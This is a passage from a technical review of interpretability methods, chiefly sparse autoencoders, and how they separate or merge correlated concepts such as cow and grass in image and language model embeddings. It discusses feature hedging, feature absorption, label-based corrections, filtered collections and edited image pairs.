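Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can merge concepts that occur together, even though they don't rely on independence or factorised support. Their main assumption is that only a few of the many concepts a model can represent appear in any one image, which can hold however strongly the concepts are correlated. SAEs work on the embeddings of an existing model. Most of the evidence on when they merge concepts that occur together comes from language models.

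### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder with one layer each:

z = σ(W_enc(e − b_dec) + b_enc)

ê = W_dec z + b_dec

Here e is the embedding, ê is its reconstruction, and the entries of z are the SAE's latents. There are often more latents than embedding coordinates. The function σ sets most of them to zero and never gives a negative value. The rows of W_enc are reading directions, and the columns of W_dec are writing directions. Training minimises

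‖e − ê‖² + λ Σ_i z_i

The second term, the L1 penalty, makes activity costly. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents for each input.

A latent can't be negative, so it usually represents one value of a concept, such as grass, rather than the whole range of ground types. Compositional Concept Extraction also uses one vector per value.

Sparse coding is an older version of the same idea. It searches for the best z separately for each embedding, instead of computing z in one pass through an encoder.

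ICA requires concepts to be independent, but an SAE's training loss does not. An SAE can therefore return the correct directions for correlated concepts, which a method with uncorrelated scores cannot. However, the classical proofs that sparse coding recovers the true directions don't guarantee that it will. As Costa and Tolooshams (2026) note in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, these proofs typically assume that concepts are active independently and that their directions aren't too similar.

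### Feature hedging

An SAE with too few latents can't give every concept its own latent. Ideally, each latent would still represent only one concept. But Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Feature Hedging* that when concepts are correlated, a latent reduces the reconstruction error by also including part of a concept that has no latent of its own. They call this feature hedging.

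The simplest case has one latent and two perpendicular features of length 1, f₁ and f₂, where f₂ occurs only together with f₁. Suppose the latent reads and writes along the same unit direction l, without a bias. The expected error is then

E‖e‖² − lᵀE[eeᵀ]l

so the best l is the top eigenvector of E[eeᵀ]. If f₁ occurs alone with probability 0.3 and with f₂ with probability 0.1, this matrix is [[0.4, 0.1], [0.1, 0.1]]. The second row of the table swaps the two probabilities.

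| f₁ alone | f₁ with f₂ | Best direction, up to length | Error if l = f₁ | Error for the best l |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | f₁ + 0.30f₂ | 0.100 | 0.070 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | f₁ + 0.85f₂ | 0.300 | 0.046 |

In the first row, mixing raises the error on images with f₁ alone from 0 to 0.08 and lowers it on images with both features from 1 to 0.45. The squared error is lower here with two imperfect reconstructions than with one perfect and one bad. An L1 penalty of 0.1 didn't move the minimum in the loss curves that Chanin and colleagues computed for these probabilities.

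If a bias removes the average embedding and a latent stays active on every input, the calculation becomes ordinary PCA. The weights on f₂ are then 0.35 and 0.92, and independent features no longer mix.

Chanin and colleagues trained one-latent SAEs to check this, with f₁ present in 25% of inputs:

- **Independent features:** The latent learned f₁ correctly, and the bias absorbed the average of f₂.
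- **f₂ only with f₁:** The latent contained about a quarter as much f₂ as f₁. Raising the L1 penalty didn't help, because including f₂ never made the latent active on additional inputs.
- **Positive correlation, but each feature also alone:** The latent mixed in f₂ when the penalty was 0.001 but not when it was 0.1. Here a mixed latent also responds to f₂ alone, which the penalty discourages.
- **Negative correlation:** The latent included a negative amount of f₂, whatever the penalty.

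### Do more latents solve the problem?

With two latents for the two features, the toy SAE recovered both perfectly, even with the low penalty that had caused mixing before. Chanin and colleagues conclude that hedging comes from having too few latents.

The features in that test were only weakly correlated, though. Their probabilities imply linear correlations of 0.13 in the positive case and −0.11 in the negative case, compared with 0.92 in the filled cow-and-camel table.

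A stronger correlation can make merging lower the loss even when there are enough latents for every feature. Suppose f₁ and f₂ occur as cow and grass do in that table, with both in 48% of images, each alone in 2%, and neither in the remaining 48%. Two latents could represent f₁ and f₂, or they could represent (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and f₁. The merged latent reduces the total activity for an image with both features from 2 to about 1.41, but it leaves a squared error of about 0.5 whenever f₂ occurs alone. Without a bias, the merged solution has the lower loss once λ exceeds about 0.035. The sparsity penalty causes this merging, so it isn't hedging in Chanin and colleagues' sense.

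The example assumes that both features always have strength 1. If their strengths varied separately, the merged latent could not reproduce them. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, turn this kind of variation into a condition for recovery. They suppose that every embedding is a sum of exactly K features out of a large set, with directions different enough for sparse combinations to remain distinguishable. Their theorem then makes two main demands on the data:

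- Whenever one feature is active, each other feature must be absent with at least some fixed probability ρ > 0.
- For any set of active features, all combinations of strengths between 0 and 1 must occur, with a density that is neither too low nor too high.

The first condition allows strong correlation. For the cows and camels, ρ could be 0.04, because 4% of cows don't stand on grass and 4% of the grass images don't show a cow. The second condition resembles factorised support, applied to the strengths of the active features.

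Under these conditions, a dictionary with m directions recovers the most common features even if m is too small for all of them, provided it allows K active latents per input and its loss is within a constant factor of the best possible. It recovers every feature whose frequency is at least a constant C times the combined frequency of all features beyond the m most common. C doesn't depend on the number of latents or features, but it may depend on ρ, so the theorem doesn't show how many latents are needed to recover a pair as strongly correlated as cow and grass.

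Peng and colleagues give the example of someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and has a vocabulary with room for very few words. That person might invent the word "sidewalktree". But describing a tree on its own would then take two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", so separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are better once there is room for them. This reasoning fails if trees and sidewalks always appear together.

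The theorem implies that features found by a small SAE should reappear in larger ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on embeddings from two text models, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger SAE. Between 26% and 59% of directions also matched across SAEs trained on different collections of text, whereas the median for PCA was 1%. This is encouraging for correlated concepts, because correlations often differ between collections. But the tests didn't measure whether strongly correlated features were less likely to match.

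Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in real SAEs. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old latent had contained part of a concept that now had its own latent, that part should disappear from the old latent's writing direction. They therefore measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones, compared with an SAE trained equally long without the extra latents, and subtracted the movement expected along random directions.

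In SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents, hedging fell sharply as the number of latents grew, but it didn't reach zero in any of them. In one case, a new latent responded to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of this direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link style sheets. All these SAEs came from language models, chiefly Gemma-2-2b, and the study didn't test image models.

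### Feature absorption and Matryoshka SAEs

Adding latents can worsen another problem, feature absorption. Suppose an SAE has one latent for "animal" and another for "cow". A picture of a cow should activate both, but the SAE can use fewer active latents if the "cow" latent adds both concepts' directions to the reconstruction and the "animal" latent stays off. The "animal" latent then responds to every animal except cows.

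The sparsity constraint causes absorption when both concepts have latents and one concept, such as "cow", occurs only with the other, such as "animal". The "animal" latent still writes the correct direction, but its reading direction acquires a negative cow component. Reconstruction error causes hedging when one concept has no latent, and any correlation between the two concepts can be enough. Hedging mixes the missing concept into both the reading and the writing direction of a latent.

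Absorption doesn't require one concept to be a kind of the other. If every cow in a dataset stands on grass, a "grass" latent could fail to activate on images of cows for the same reason.

In an example from text, one latent in Peng and colleagues' 512-latent SAE detected words beginning with "a", including 96% of those beginning with "ab". With 2,048 latents, the corresponding latent detected only 24% of the "ab" words. A new latent detected most of them instead, and its writing direction combined the directions for "ab" and "a". In still larger SAEs, detection of words beginning with "a" improved again. The temporary drop disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active latents per input as the largest ones, which suggests that the sparsity limit had been too strict.

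Matryoshka SAEs are designed to prevent absorption by nesting dictionaries of different sizes. For instance, the first 128 latents must reconstruct the embedding on their own, then the first 512, and so on. An early "animal" latent can no longer stay off for cows, because the inner dictionary may have no "cow" latent to replace it. But the inner dictionaries are themselves small SAEs, so they are prone to hedging.

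Because the two problems push the reading direction in opposite ways, Chanin and colleagues tried to balance them by giving less weight to the inner dictionaries' losses. In a toy model with one general feature and three equally common specific ones, a weight of 0.25 nearly cancelled both problems. When the specific features had different frequencies, no single weight worked for all three.

The experiments on Gemma-2-2b used five nested dictionaries, and the loss for each smaller dictionary had a fixed fraction of the weight given to the loss for the next larger one. With a fraction of about 0.75, the results on several benchmarks were better than those of either an ordinary SAE or a standard Matryoshka SAE.

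However, larger weights on the inner dictionaries did better on the benchmark closest to the problem of correlated concepts, even though they should increase hedging. This benchmark starts with a classifier trained on texts in which two properties, such as profession and gender, always coincide, then measures how well removing a few latents can undo the classifier's reliance on the unwanted property. Chanin and colleagues could not fully explain this result.

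### Is overlap between directions a fault?

So far, a latent that writes parts of two concepts has counted as an error. But the model itself may store correlated concepts in overlapping directions. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found a reason why training can produce this. They trained small autoencoders on lists showing which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage of Wikipedia. Each word i has a direction w_i, and the model reconstructs its presence x_i as

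ReLU(‖w_i‖²x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i · w_j)x_j + b_i)

The sum over the other words is called interference. If words occurred independently, interference would be noise, and the model would do best to keep the words' directions nearly perpendicular or remove the noise with the ReLU. When words are correlated, interference can be useful evidence. For example, the presence of "December" helped the model reconstruct "Christmas".

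The effect was large for words about the Beatles. The model could barely reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word present, but explained more than half of its variance in real passages. In 81% of the passages containing the word, the other words improved its reconstruction. A negative bias and the ReLU kept the model from reconstructing "Beatles" in similar passages that lacked the word. This useful overlap was more common when the model had to compress strongly or when training penalised large weights.

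Image encoders could represent "cow" and "grass" with overlapping directions for the same reason, although Prieto and colleagues studied only small models, mostly on text. If image encoders do this, an accurate SAE's writing directions for the two concepts must also overlap, so making them perpendicular would be a mistake.

The angle between two directions doesn't show how much they interact in the data. Costa and Tolooshams therefore define effective interference, which for writing directions d_i and d_j of length 1 is

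I_ij = (d_i · d_j) E[z_i z_j] = ρ_ij π_ij M_ij

Here ρ_ij is the cosine between the two latents' directions, π_ij is the fraction of images in which both latents are active, and M_ij is the average product of their strengths in those images. If the cosine is 0.5 and both strengths are 1, the effective interference is 0.24 for latents active together in 48% of images and 0.01 for latents active together in 2%. If two latents are never active together, it is zero whatever the cosine.

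Interference is called constructive when it is positive, meaning that the two contributions reinforce each other in the reconstruction. This may or may not make the reconstruction more accurate.

An SAE's design affects how it handles correlated concepts. Costa and Tolooshams trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on the language model Pythia-160M. The most restricted version had no bias and used the same unit-length direction to read and write each latent. It tended to make directions perpendicular when their latents were often active together, even though overlap across the whole dictionary increased. Such an SAE would therefore push correlated concepts most strongly toward perpendicular directions. If the encoder stores those concepts in overlapping directions, the SAE could distort them, but the experiments couldn't test this because the true directions were unknown.

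SAEs with separate reading and writing directions avoided this conflict. Pairs of latents that were often active together kept overlapping writing directions, but each latent's reading direction hardly responded to the other's writing direction. The first section's example of an animal and the ground works the same way. Costa and Tolooshams found similar patterns in SAEs trained directly on images of handwritten digits.

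### Matching latents to objects in photographs

The best-documented result in vision models is that SAEs find nameable directions more often than older methods do. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) used DINOv3, a later version of DINO, to embed small image patches, and trained SAEs on those embeddings. They tested the latents on ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which every region has a label such as "person" or "toilet".

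Each class was matched to the single latent that best predicts which patches belong to it. Average precision is 1 if that latent ranks every patch of the class above all patches outside the class. The table gives the mean average precision over classes, the share of classes with an average precision of at least 0.3, and purity, the precision among the 16 patches that activate a direction most strongly.

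| Method | Mean average precision | Classes above 0.3 | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 0.031 | 2.6% | 0.795 |
| PCA | 0.093 | 7.9% | 0.612 |
| Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation | 0.088 | 7.9% | 0.696 |
| SAE with ReLU | 0.224 | 26.4% | 0.748 |
| Matryoshka SAE with TopK | 0.389 | 57.6% | 0.788 |

The SAEs had 16,384 latents, far more than PCA had components, which makes a good match more likely. That can't be the whole explanation, because k-means had just as many clusters and scored lowest on average precision.

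Using patches probably makes some correlated concepts easier to separate. A cow and the grass below it occur in the same image but largely in different patches, so a latent that responded to both would score badly on "cow". Patches don't help separate an object's colour from its shape, because both occur in the same patches. The separation is also incomplete for cow and grass, because the rest of the image influences each patch's DINOv3 embedding.

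The main results don't show whether classes that often occur together were harder to find, and they don't include ICA. In a second test, on photographs of fish, Beattie and colleagues found that SAEs were worse at recovering body parts that covered fewer patches. Any test of correlation therefore needs to control for concept frequency, since a concept may be hard to recover simply because it is rare.

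### Stability is not separation

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, suspected that the encoder was partly responsible for the instability of SAEs across random seeds, because one pass through it often gives a poor estimate of z. Their method, ConSDL, returns to sparse coding:

1. For each embedding, search for the best sparse z under the current dictionary.
2. Keep the active latents and recalculate their strengths without the sparsity penalty, which had made them too small.
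3. Update the dictionary to reduce the reconstruction error, with a penalty on pairs of very similar directions that are active on the same input.

On two vision and two language models, the directions ConSDL found in different runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.84 after matching, and the correlation between their activations was 0.78. These figures were 17.6% and 35.9% higher than the averages for six kinds of SAE, but only 1.9% and 13.3% higher than the best SAE on each measure. For the vision model CLIP, ConSDL found about 9,000 directions that were stable across runs, while a ReLU SAE found about 4,000.

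A stable direction can still mix concepts. For two correlated concepts of equal variance, PCA returns their sum and difference every time, and the one-latent SAE above has a single best direction that also mixes its features. In Choi and colleagues' synthetic tests, methods with more stable directions recovered the true directions better, and ConSDL recovered them almost perfectly. But the concepts in these tests were active independently of each other, so the results provide no evidence about correlated concepts.

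The penalty in step 3 reduced the number of near-duplicate directions in CLIP from 5,564 to 1, out of 12,288. However, it acts on directions that are active together, so it could also do harm by pushing apart correlated concepts that the encoder stores in overlapping directions.

One example from CLIP suggests that concepts that occur together can be partly separated. A ReLU SAE had a single latent for beer bottles, whereas ConSDL had five related ones, including latents for bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. Any two of the five were active on some of the same images but responded to different regions. Choi and colleagues chose this example to illustrate finer concepts, and didn't test the separation with labelled images.

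Instability may also have a cause that better optimisation cannot remove. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that many concepts vary continuously along curves or surfaces in the embedding space. An SAE can cover such a curve with several latents, each for a limited range of values, and different runs can divide the curve in different but equally valid ways. They found that SAEs often fragment continuous concepts like this in language models. If the same happens with hue in image models, two latents for neighbouring hues might look like correlated concepts when they are parts of one.

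### Changing one attribute at a time

A latent can match the label "striped belly" because it responds to stripes, or because it responds to something else that striped birds tend to share. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) edited photographs to test which was the case. Leemann and colleagues did not do this kind of check when they matched directions to bird attributes.

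They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on embeddings from CLIP and DINOv2. For each bird attribute annotated in CUB and each object label in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, they found up to three latents that together best predicted the label. They subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size, because having more latents to choose from improves the best match even by chance.

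An image generator then produced pairs of pictures that were meant to differ in one respect. In the bird pictures, it changed one attribute, for example turning a solid breast into a spotted one, and kept the pose and background. In the scenes, it removed one kind of object, such as all the umbrellas. The researchers checked the edits with a classifier and by hand. If the matched latents represent the attribute, those for "spotted" should switch on and those for "solid" should switch off. The response score is the average change in the latents that should switch on minus the average change in those that should switch off.

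A better match did not always come with a better response score. For TopK SAEs on CLIP's bird embeddings, the match improved up to 2,048 latents, but the response score peaked early and then fell sharply. On the everyday scenes, the match generally kept improving or levelled off as SAEs grew, while the response score eventually declined for most SAE types. For this reason, Klotz and colleagues recommend medium-sized dictionaries.

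Larger SAEs should hedge less, but in these tests they often responded less reliably to the concept itself, which complicates the case for adding latents. One possible explanation is that a larger dictionary contains more latents for specific combinations, such as a striped belly on a particular kind of bird. These latents could match the labels well but fail to switch on when the stripes appear on another bird. Absorption could have a similar effect. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

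Klotz and colleagues also checked the latents matched to attributes that the edit did not change, and these latents remained stable. This is evidence against severe merging. But the test measures only whether a latent is on or off, so a latent that contains a small amount of a second concept could pass.

None of these vision studies measured hedging or reported how results depended on how strongly the concepts were correlated, so it is unclear how often SAEs merge correlated concepts in image models. The edited bird pictures could help answer this. One could group attributes by how strongly they correlate with others in the original photographs, match the groups for frequency, and compare how selectively each group's latents respond.

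## What do labels, image pairs and varied datasets add?

The methods so far start from one collection of unlabelled images, and each needs an assumption to settle what the images alone don't determine. Extra information can replace part of that assumption. This information can be a few labels, several collections that contain the concepts at different rates, or pairs of images that differ in a single concept.

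### Correcting a trained model with 100 labels

Many of the VAEs that Träuble and colleagues trained on correlated Shapes3D images had spread object size and azimuth over the same two latents. The researchers corrected this after training:

1. Take a small set of images labelled with their size and azimuth.
2. Train boosted trees to predict the two concepts from the latents, and pick out the two latents that matter most.
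3. Fit a linear regression from those two latents to the two concepts, using the same labels.
4. Replace the two latents with the regression's predictions.

The table gives the pairwise entanglement score for size and azimuth, averaged over 180 models per row.

| Correlation width | No labels | 100 labels | 1,000 labels | 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
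| σ = 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Other pairs of concepts score 0.07 to 0.09, so the correction removed almost all of the extra mixing at σ = 0.4 and about two thirds of it at σ = 0.2. More labels add little because the regression has only six numbers to fit. Any remaining mixing is presumably nonlinear or involves other latents.

The linear correction fails when the model spreads the two concepts over more than two latents, and for concepts without a natural order, such as colour. For these cases Träuble and colleagues used a small neural network and 1,000 labels. At σ = 0.2 the score fell from 0.30 to 0.16 for colour and size, but only from 0.25 to 0.20 for colour and azimuth. On size and azimuth the network scored 0.26, worse than the linear regression with 100 labels. The labelled images for the network also came from a set in which all concepts were independent, so someone with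 only correlated photographs would have to find such images elsewhere.

### Learning a label from the wrong concept

If 100 labels help this much, it seems natural to label everything and train the network on the labels directly, as concept bottleneck models do. One network predicts a list of labelled concepts, and a second predicts the class from that list alone. In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) asked whether the first network detects each concept or infers it from a correlated one.

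They trained it on 112 attributes of the CUB birds and on 43 concepts, such as colours, shapes and symbols, in 50,000 photographs of German traffic signs. For each pair of concepts, they then split the test images into "dependent" images, which show both concepts or neither, and "independent" images, which show exactly one. A network that recognises each concept by its own appearance should do about equally well on both groups.

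In the bird data, accuracy on independent images was lower the more positively correlated two attributes were, and the pattern was reversed for negatively correlated attributes. The traffic sign data suggested the same trend, but only 18 of 903 pairs had enough images to test, and the confidence intervals were wide.

Erasing a concept from the picture gives more direct evidence. In one bird photograph, the network still confidently predicted the bill's colour, length and shape after the bill was erased, and two of the three predictions remained after the whole head was erased. On traffic signs, the digits 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.64. Erasing the 1 barely changed the network's output for either digit, while erasing the 2 changed both. The accuracy test had suggested the opposite, because the network recognised the 2 less well on independent images. Heidemann and colleagues suspect that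 other correlated features were involved, which a test of two concepts at a time can't reveal.

Exact figures come from experiments on rendered scenes with two to four solid shapes each. When a torus and an icosphere (a many-sided near-sphere) always appeared together, the network learned to recognize the torus but not the icosphere. Its accuracy on uncorrelated test images was 99.5% for the torus and 43.1% for the icosphere. As the correlation increased, accuracy on the icosphere began to drop at about 0.9, or at a lower value when there was less training data. Correlation between two concepts can also reduce accuracy on a third. When cubes always appeared with cones, accuracy on cylinders fell to 80.7%, although cylinders were correlated with neither. This was probably because the network had not learned the features that cubes and cylinders share. Training a separate network for each shape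 restored accuracy on cylinders to about 99%.

A simple remedy is to give more weight to images that show only one of the two shapes. At a correlation of 0.88, a weight of 12 raised the icosphere's accuracy from 93.4% to 97.0%. At 0.94, a weight of 14 raised it from 71.9% to 80.6%. The remedy can't work at a correlation of 1, because no images show only one of the shapes.

Directions fitted to labels after training have a similar weakness, as with the overlapping "beard" and "necktie" directions. To measure its effects, Erogullari and colleagues stamped a date on 40% of the training photographs of blond people and on 0.5% of the others. They also added a white box to about half of the stamped pictures and a tenth of the rest. The classifier learned to rely on the stamp. When the stamp's direction was fitted on its own, subtracting it helped slightly on stamped test images but clearly reduced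 accuracy on clean ones. Subtracting a direction they had pushed towards being perpendicular to those of the other concepts worked well on both.

But an encoder may store correlated concepts in overlapping directions, and fitting the labels jointly allows for this overlap. In the earlier example, fitting the two concepts separately gave d₁ + 0.6d₂ and d₂ + 0.6d₁. A single regression of the embeddings on both labels would return d₁ and d₂, whatever the angle between them.

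### Independence given the label

Another idea is to train one latent per label and force the latents to be independent, so that no latent encodes another label's concept. Funke, Vicol and colleagues prove in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) that this can't work for correlated concepts, even when every image is labelled. If one latent determines a fruit's shape and another determines its colour, the latents are at least as dependent as shape and colour are. Forcing them to be independent therefore makes at least one of them lose information about its own concept. PCA and ICA, which don't use labels, have the same problem.

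They propose a weaker requirement. For concepts z₁ and z₂ and their latents u₁ and u₂,

I(u₁; u₂ | z₁) = 0 and I(u₁; u₂ | z₂) = 0

where I is the mutual information, which is zero only for independent variables. In the cow-and-camel data, the latent for the ground may then indicate grass far more often for cows than for camels. But among cows alone, the animal latent may carry no information about the ground, so a cow on sand has to register as strongly as a cow on grass.

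The residual that ICA returned for the fruit satisfies the first condition because it is independent of shape, but it violates the second because, among equally yellow fruits, the longer ones have a lower residual.

A small regression problem illustrates the difference numerically. Suppose shape z₁ and colour z₂ each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The model receives noisy versions of them, x₁ and x₂, each with a noise variance of 0.1. Labels are available for both shape and colour. The table shows the best linear estimate of colour under each requirement, and how much of colour's variance it explains on the training distribution and after the correlation disappears.

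| Requirement | Estimate of colour | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.81x₂ + 0.14x₁ | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Labels, independent latents | 1.07x₂ − 0.46x₁ | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Labels, conditionally independent latents | 0.91x₂ | 90.9% | 90.9% |

(The noise variance and the last weight are the values that reproduce the percentages in the paper, which prints them as 0.01 and 1.)

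With labels only, the model uses shape to help estimate colour because its colour input is noisy. If we ignore the noise, a long red fruit with z = (1, −1) gets a colour of −0.67 instead of −1, so it looks less red than it is. Forced independence overshoots to −1.53 because of the same symmetric whitening as in the fruit example. Conditional independence gives −0.91, and the small remaining error is the usual shrinkage under noise, which doesn't depend on the fruit's shape.

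Without noise, labels alone would give the right answer at any correlation below 1. This may be part of why 100 labels worked so well on clean rendered images, and it suggests that photographs will be harder.

To train a network this way, Funke and colleagues take images with the same label for one concept, such as all the cows in a batch, and shuffle the remaining latents among them. A second network learns to tell shuffled combinations from real ones, while the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. They tested this on celebrity photographs selected so that most men smiled and most women didn't. A network trained on labels alone failed to recognise 49% of non-smiling men, and conditional independence cut this to 25%. Forced independence did poorly on images with the same correlation as the training set.

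One in four is still a high error rate. The shuffling also works only for concepts with separate values, and someone has to decide beforehand which correlations the model should ignore.

### Collections filtered by concept

Labelling every image is expensive, but sorting images into collections is often easy. A search for "long fruit" returns a collection selected for length, without a label for anything else. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning*, study what such collections reveal. They assume that some invertible process turns underlying variables Z into images, and that each concept is a linear score aᵀZ. A filtered collection keeps images whose score, measured with Gaussian noise, equals a chosen value b. This changes the log-probability of an image, relative to the unfiltered collection, by

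−(aᵀZ − b)² / 2σ² + constant

where σ² is the noise variance here. The distribution of the unfiltered images has cancelled out, and the correlations went with it. Long fruit is yellower than average, so a collection of long fruit contains extra yellow. But among fruits of the same length, filtering doesn't favour any colour, so the ratio depends on length alone. An ideal classifier trained to tell filtered from unfiltered images would have to ignore colour.

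Their theorem says that n concepts are identifiable, up to order, scale and a constant shift, from n + 2 collections, one of them unfiltered. It places no restriction on how the concepts are distributed in the unfiltered images. The main conditions concern the filters:

- For any two concepts, some collection is filtered on the first but not on the second, and another on the second but not on the first.
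- The filters together involve enough different combinations of concepts, and they don't all select the same values.

For shape and colour, four collections would be enough: all fruit, long fruit, yellow fruit, and fruit that is both round and red. If every filter for length also selected for yellow, the first condition would fail and the two concepts would be indistinguishable. This can easily happen by accident. For example, a person collecting pictures of cows may prefer typical-looking ones, and so also select for grass.

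In simulations with two to four concepts, Rajendran and colleagues trained networks to distinguish each filtered collection from the unfiltered one. The recovered scores had average correlations of 0.86 to 0.98 with the true scores. The theorem assumes an ideal classifier, but the torus and the icosphere show that a real classifier may learn a correlated concept instead when few images distinguish it from the intended one.

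Rajendran and colleagues also looked at CLIP, since captions act somewhat like filters. All images captioned "a red flower", for example, form a collection selected on two concepts. They embedded Shapes3D images with two CLIP models, used labels to fit a direction for each concept, and tested the directions on held-out images. Along the direction for shape, the scores of cubes, cylinders, balls and ellipsoids clustered around separate values, and the scores from the two models were roughly linearly related, as the theorem predicts. They caution that CLIP's training objective doesn't match their theory, so the theorem doesn't explain the result. The result also provides no evidence about correlated concepts, because the concepts in Shapes3D are independent and the directions were fitted using labels.

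### Differences between classes

Class labels are the most common extra information. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) examines how much they help to identify concepts when nothing is known about the concepts themselves. In the paper's example, sharks are predators with sleek bodies that live in the ocean, and turtles have shells and also live in the ocean. A table of zeros and ones records which concepts each class influences. The learner isn't given this table and searches for the sparsest one that fits the images.

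Comparing two classes separates the concepts that belong to only one of them from all the concepts of the other. For example, comparing sharks with turtles separates "predator" and "sleek body", as a group, from "ocean" and "shell". It can't separate "predator" from "sleek body", because both belong only to sharks. Separating those two requires another class, such as a sleek fish that eats plants.

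Zheng, Xie and Zhang turn this into a condition called structural diversity. For every concept, there must be a set of classes in which only one class has that concept and each of the other concepts appears in at least one of the remaining classes. Comparing dog breeds, for example, cannot separate furriness from barking if every breed has both traits. With some technical assumptions, the condition makes every class-dependent concept identifiable up to order and an invertible rescaling, even if the image-generating process is nonlinear.

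The theory assumes that the class explains all correlation between concepts. Wings and feathers occur together across animals, but the theory assumes they vary independently within the class "bird". This assumption holds for camels and sand if the pictures of camels show no further correlation, but it fails for foot length and height, which remain correlated within the class "person" because both depend on age.

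In synthetic tests, recovery was better on data that met the conditions than on data that didn't. On five real image collections, Zheng, Xie and Zhang varied one recovered concept at a time and inspected the pictures. For pullovers, they found concepts for sleeve length, torso length and shoulder width. Some concepts in other collections, including photographs of faces, remained entangled. True concept values weren't available for comparison, so the inspection shows only that the concepts look sensible, and a small contribution from a correlated concept could go unnoticed.

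### Pairs that differ in one concept

Two frames of a video may show the same scene with only one thing moved. Träuble and colleagues trained β-VAEs on such pairs with a method called Ada-GVAE, which doesn't need to know which concept changed:

1. Encode both images, which gives a distribution for each latent.
2. For each latent, measure how far apart the two distributions are, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
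3. Treat the latent with the largest divergence as the one that changed.
4. Average the distributions of all other latents over the pair, so that both images share them.
5. Reconstruct both images from the shared latents and each image's own version of the changed one.

Suppose a model stores the sum and the difference of size and azimuth, each divided by √2. If only size changes between the two images, by δ, both latents change, but step 4 averages one of them. If it averages the difference, the reconstructions differ by δ/2 in size instead of δ, and by δ/2 in azimuth instead of 0. The reconstruction loss penalises this error, which a model with separate latents for size and azimuth avoids.

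The image pairs in the main experiment preserved the correlation between size and azimuth. When size changed, its new value came from the distribution of sizes for that azimuth, so the change was usually small and large objects at small azimuths stayed as rare as before. The pairs still help because the method uses the direction of a change, not how often each combination occurs. The method would fail only if the correlation were perfect, because then no pair could differ in just one of the two concepts.

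The models often reached a perfect DCI score on Shapes3D, however strong the correlation. Results were similarly good in a further experiment that did break the correlation, by letting the second image of a pair take any value of the changed concept. Of the remedies for correlated concepts, using image pairs has the best results on trained models, but it relies on pairs in which exactly one concept changes. In a video of a cow walking from grass onto sand, the cow's position, the ground and the light may all change at once.

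Ada-GVAE trains a new model, but image pairs could also reveal the concepts in an existing one. If e = Dz, the embeddings of two images that differ only in concept k differ by a multiple of the k-th column of D. One pair per concept would give all of D, up to the order and scale of its columns, and inverting D would give M.

### Making the missing images

Image editors can now produce such pairs. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, made 100 pairs for each of eight concepts, including age, emotion and object size. They generated a neutral picture and used an editing model to change it in opposite directions, for example making a person happier in one version and sadder in the other, with instructions to keep the subject, pose, framing and background. They inspected every pair by hand and redid the failed edits,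 fewer than 5%. The concept's direction was the average difference between the two versions' representations inside a model that generates both text and images.

Adding these directions during generation worked well in one of three models, which scored 0.83. The other two scored 0.44 and 0.43. A score of 1 means that a judging model recognised the intended change in every picture at every strength. The judge only chose which picture showed more of the concept, so the test doesn't measure whether a correlated concept also changed.

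The main risk with edited images is that changing one attribute also changes others correlated with it, because the editor learned from correlated photographs too. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) warns that a text prompt doesn't specify which properties depend on which, so the model relies on correlations in its training data and even a small edit can cause spurious changes. According to *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), some fast image-editing methods change hair colour and the correlated gender together. *SAEdit* (2025), which edits images through a sparse autoencoder on the text prompt, says that biases in the underlying image generator limit how well it can isolate an attribute.

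If every request for an older face also adds glasses, averaging over more pairs doesn't remove the error. The average difference still contains both age and glasses, just like a direction fitted to correlated labels. Someone checking the pairs by hand would notice a cow that has lost its grass, but could easily miss a slight shift in skin tone or lighting.

Generated images can also be added to the training data to supply rare combinations of concepts. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) does this for classifiers that rely on spurious correlations, using a learned dictionary of concepts to decide what to change in each picture. The dictionary must therefore separate the two correlated concepts before it can be used to generate images that teach a classifier to separate them. Real photographs of rare combinations, such as a cow on a beach, don't depend on such a dictionary.
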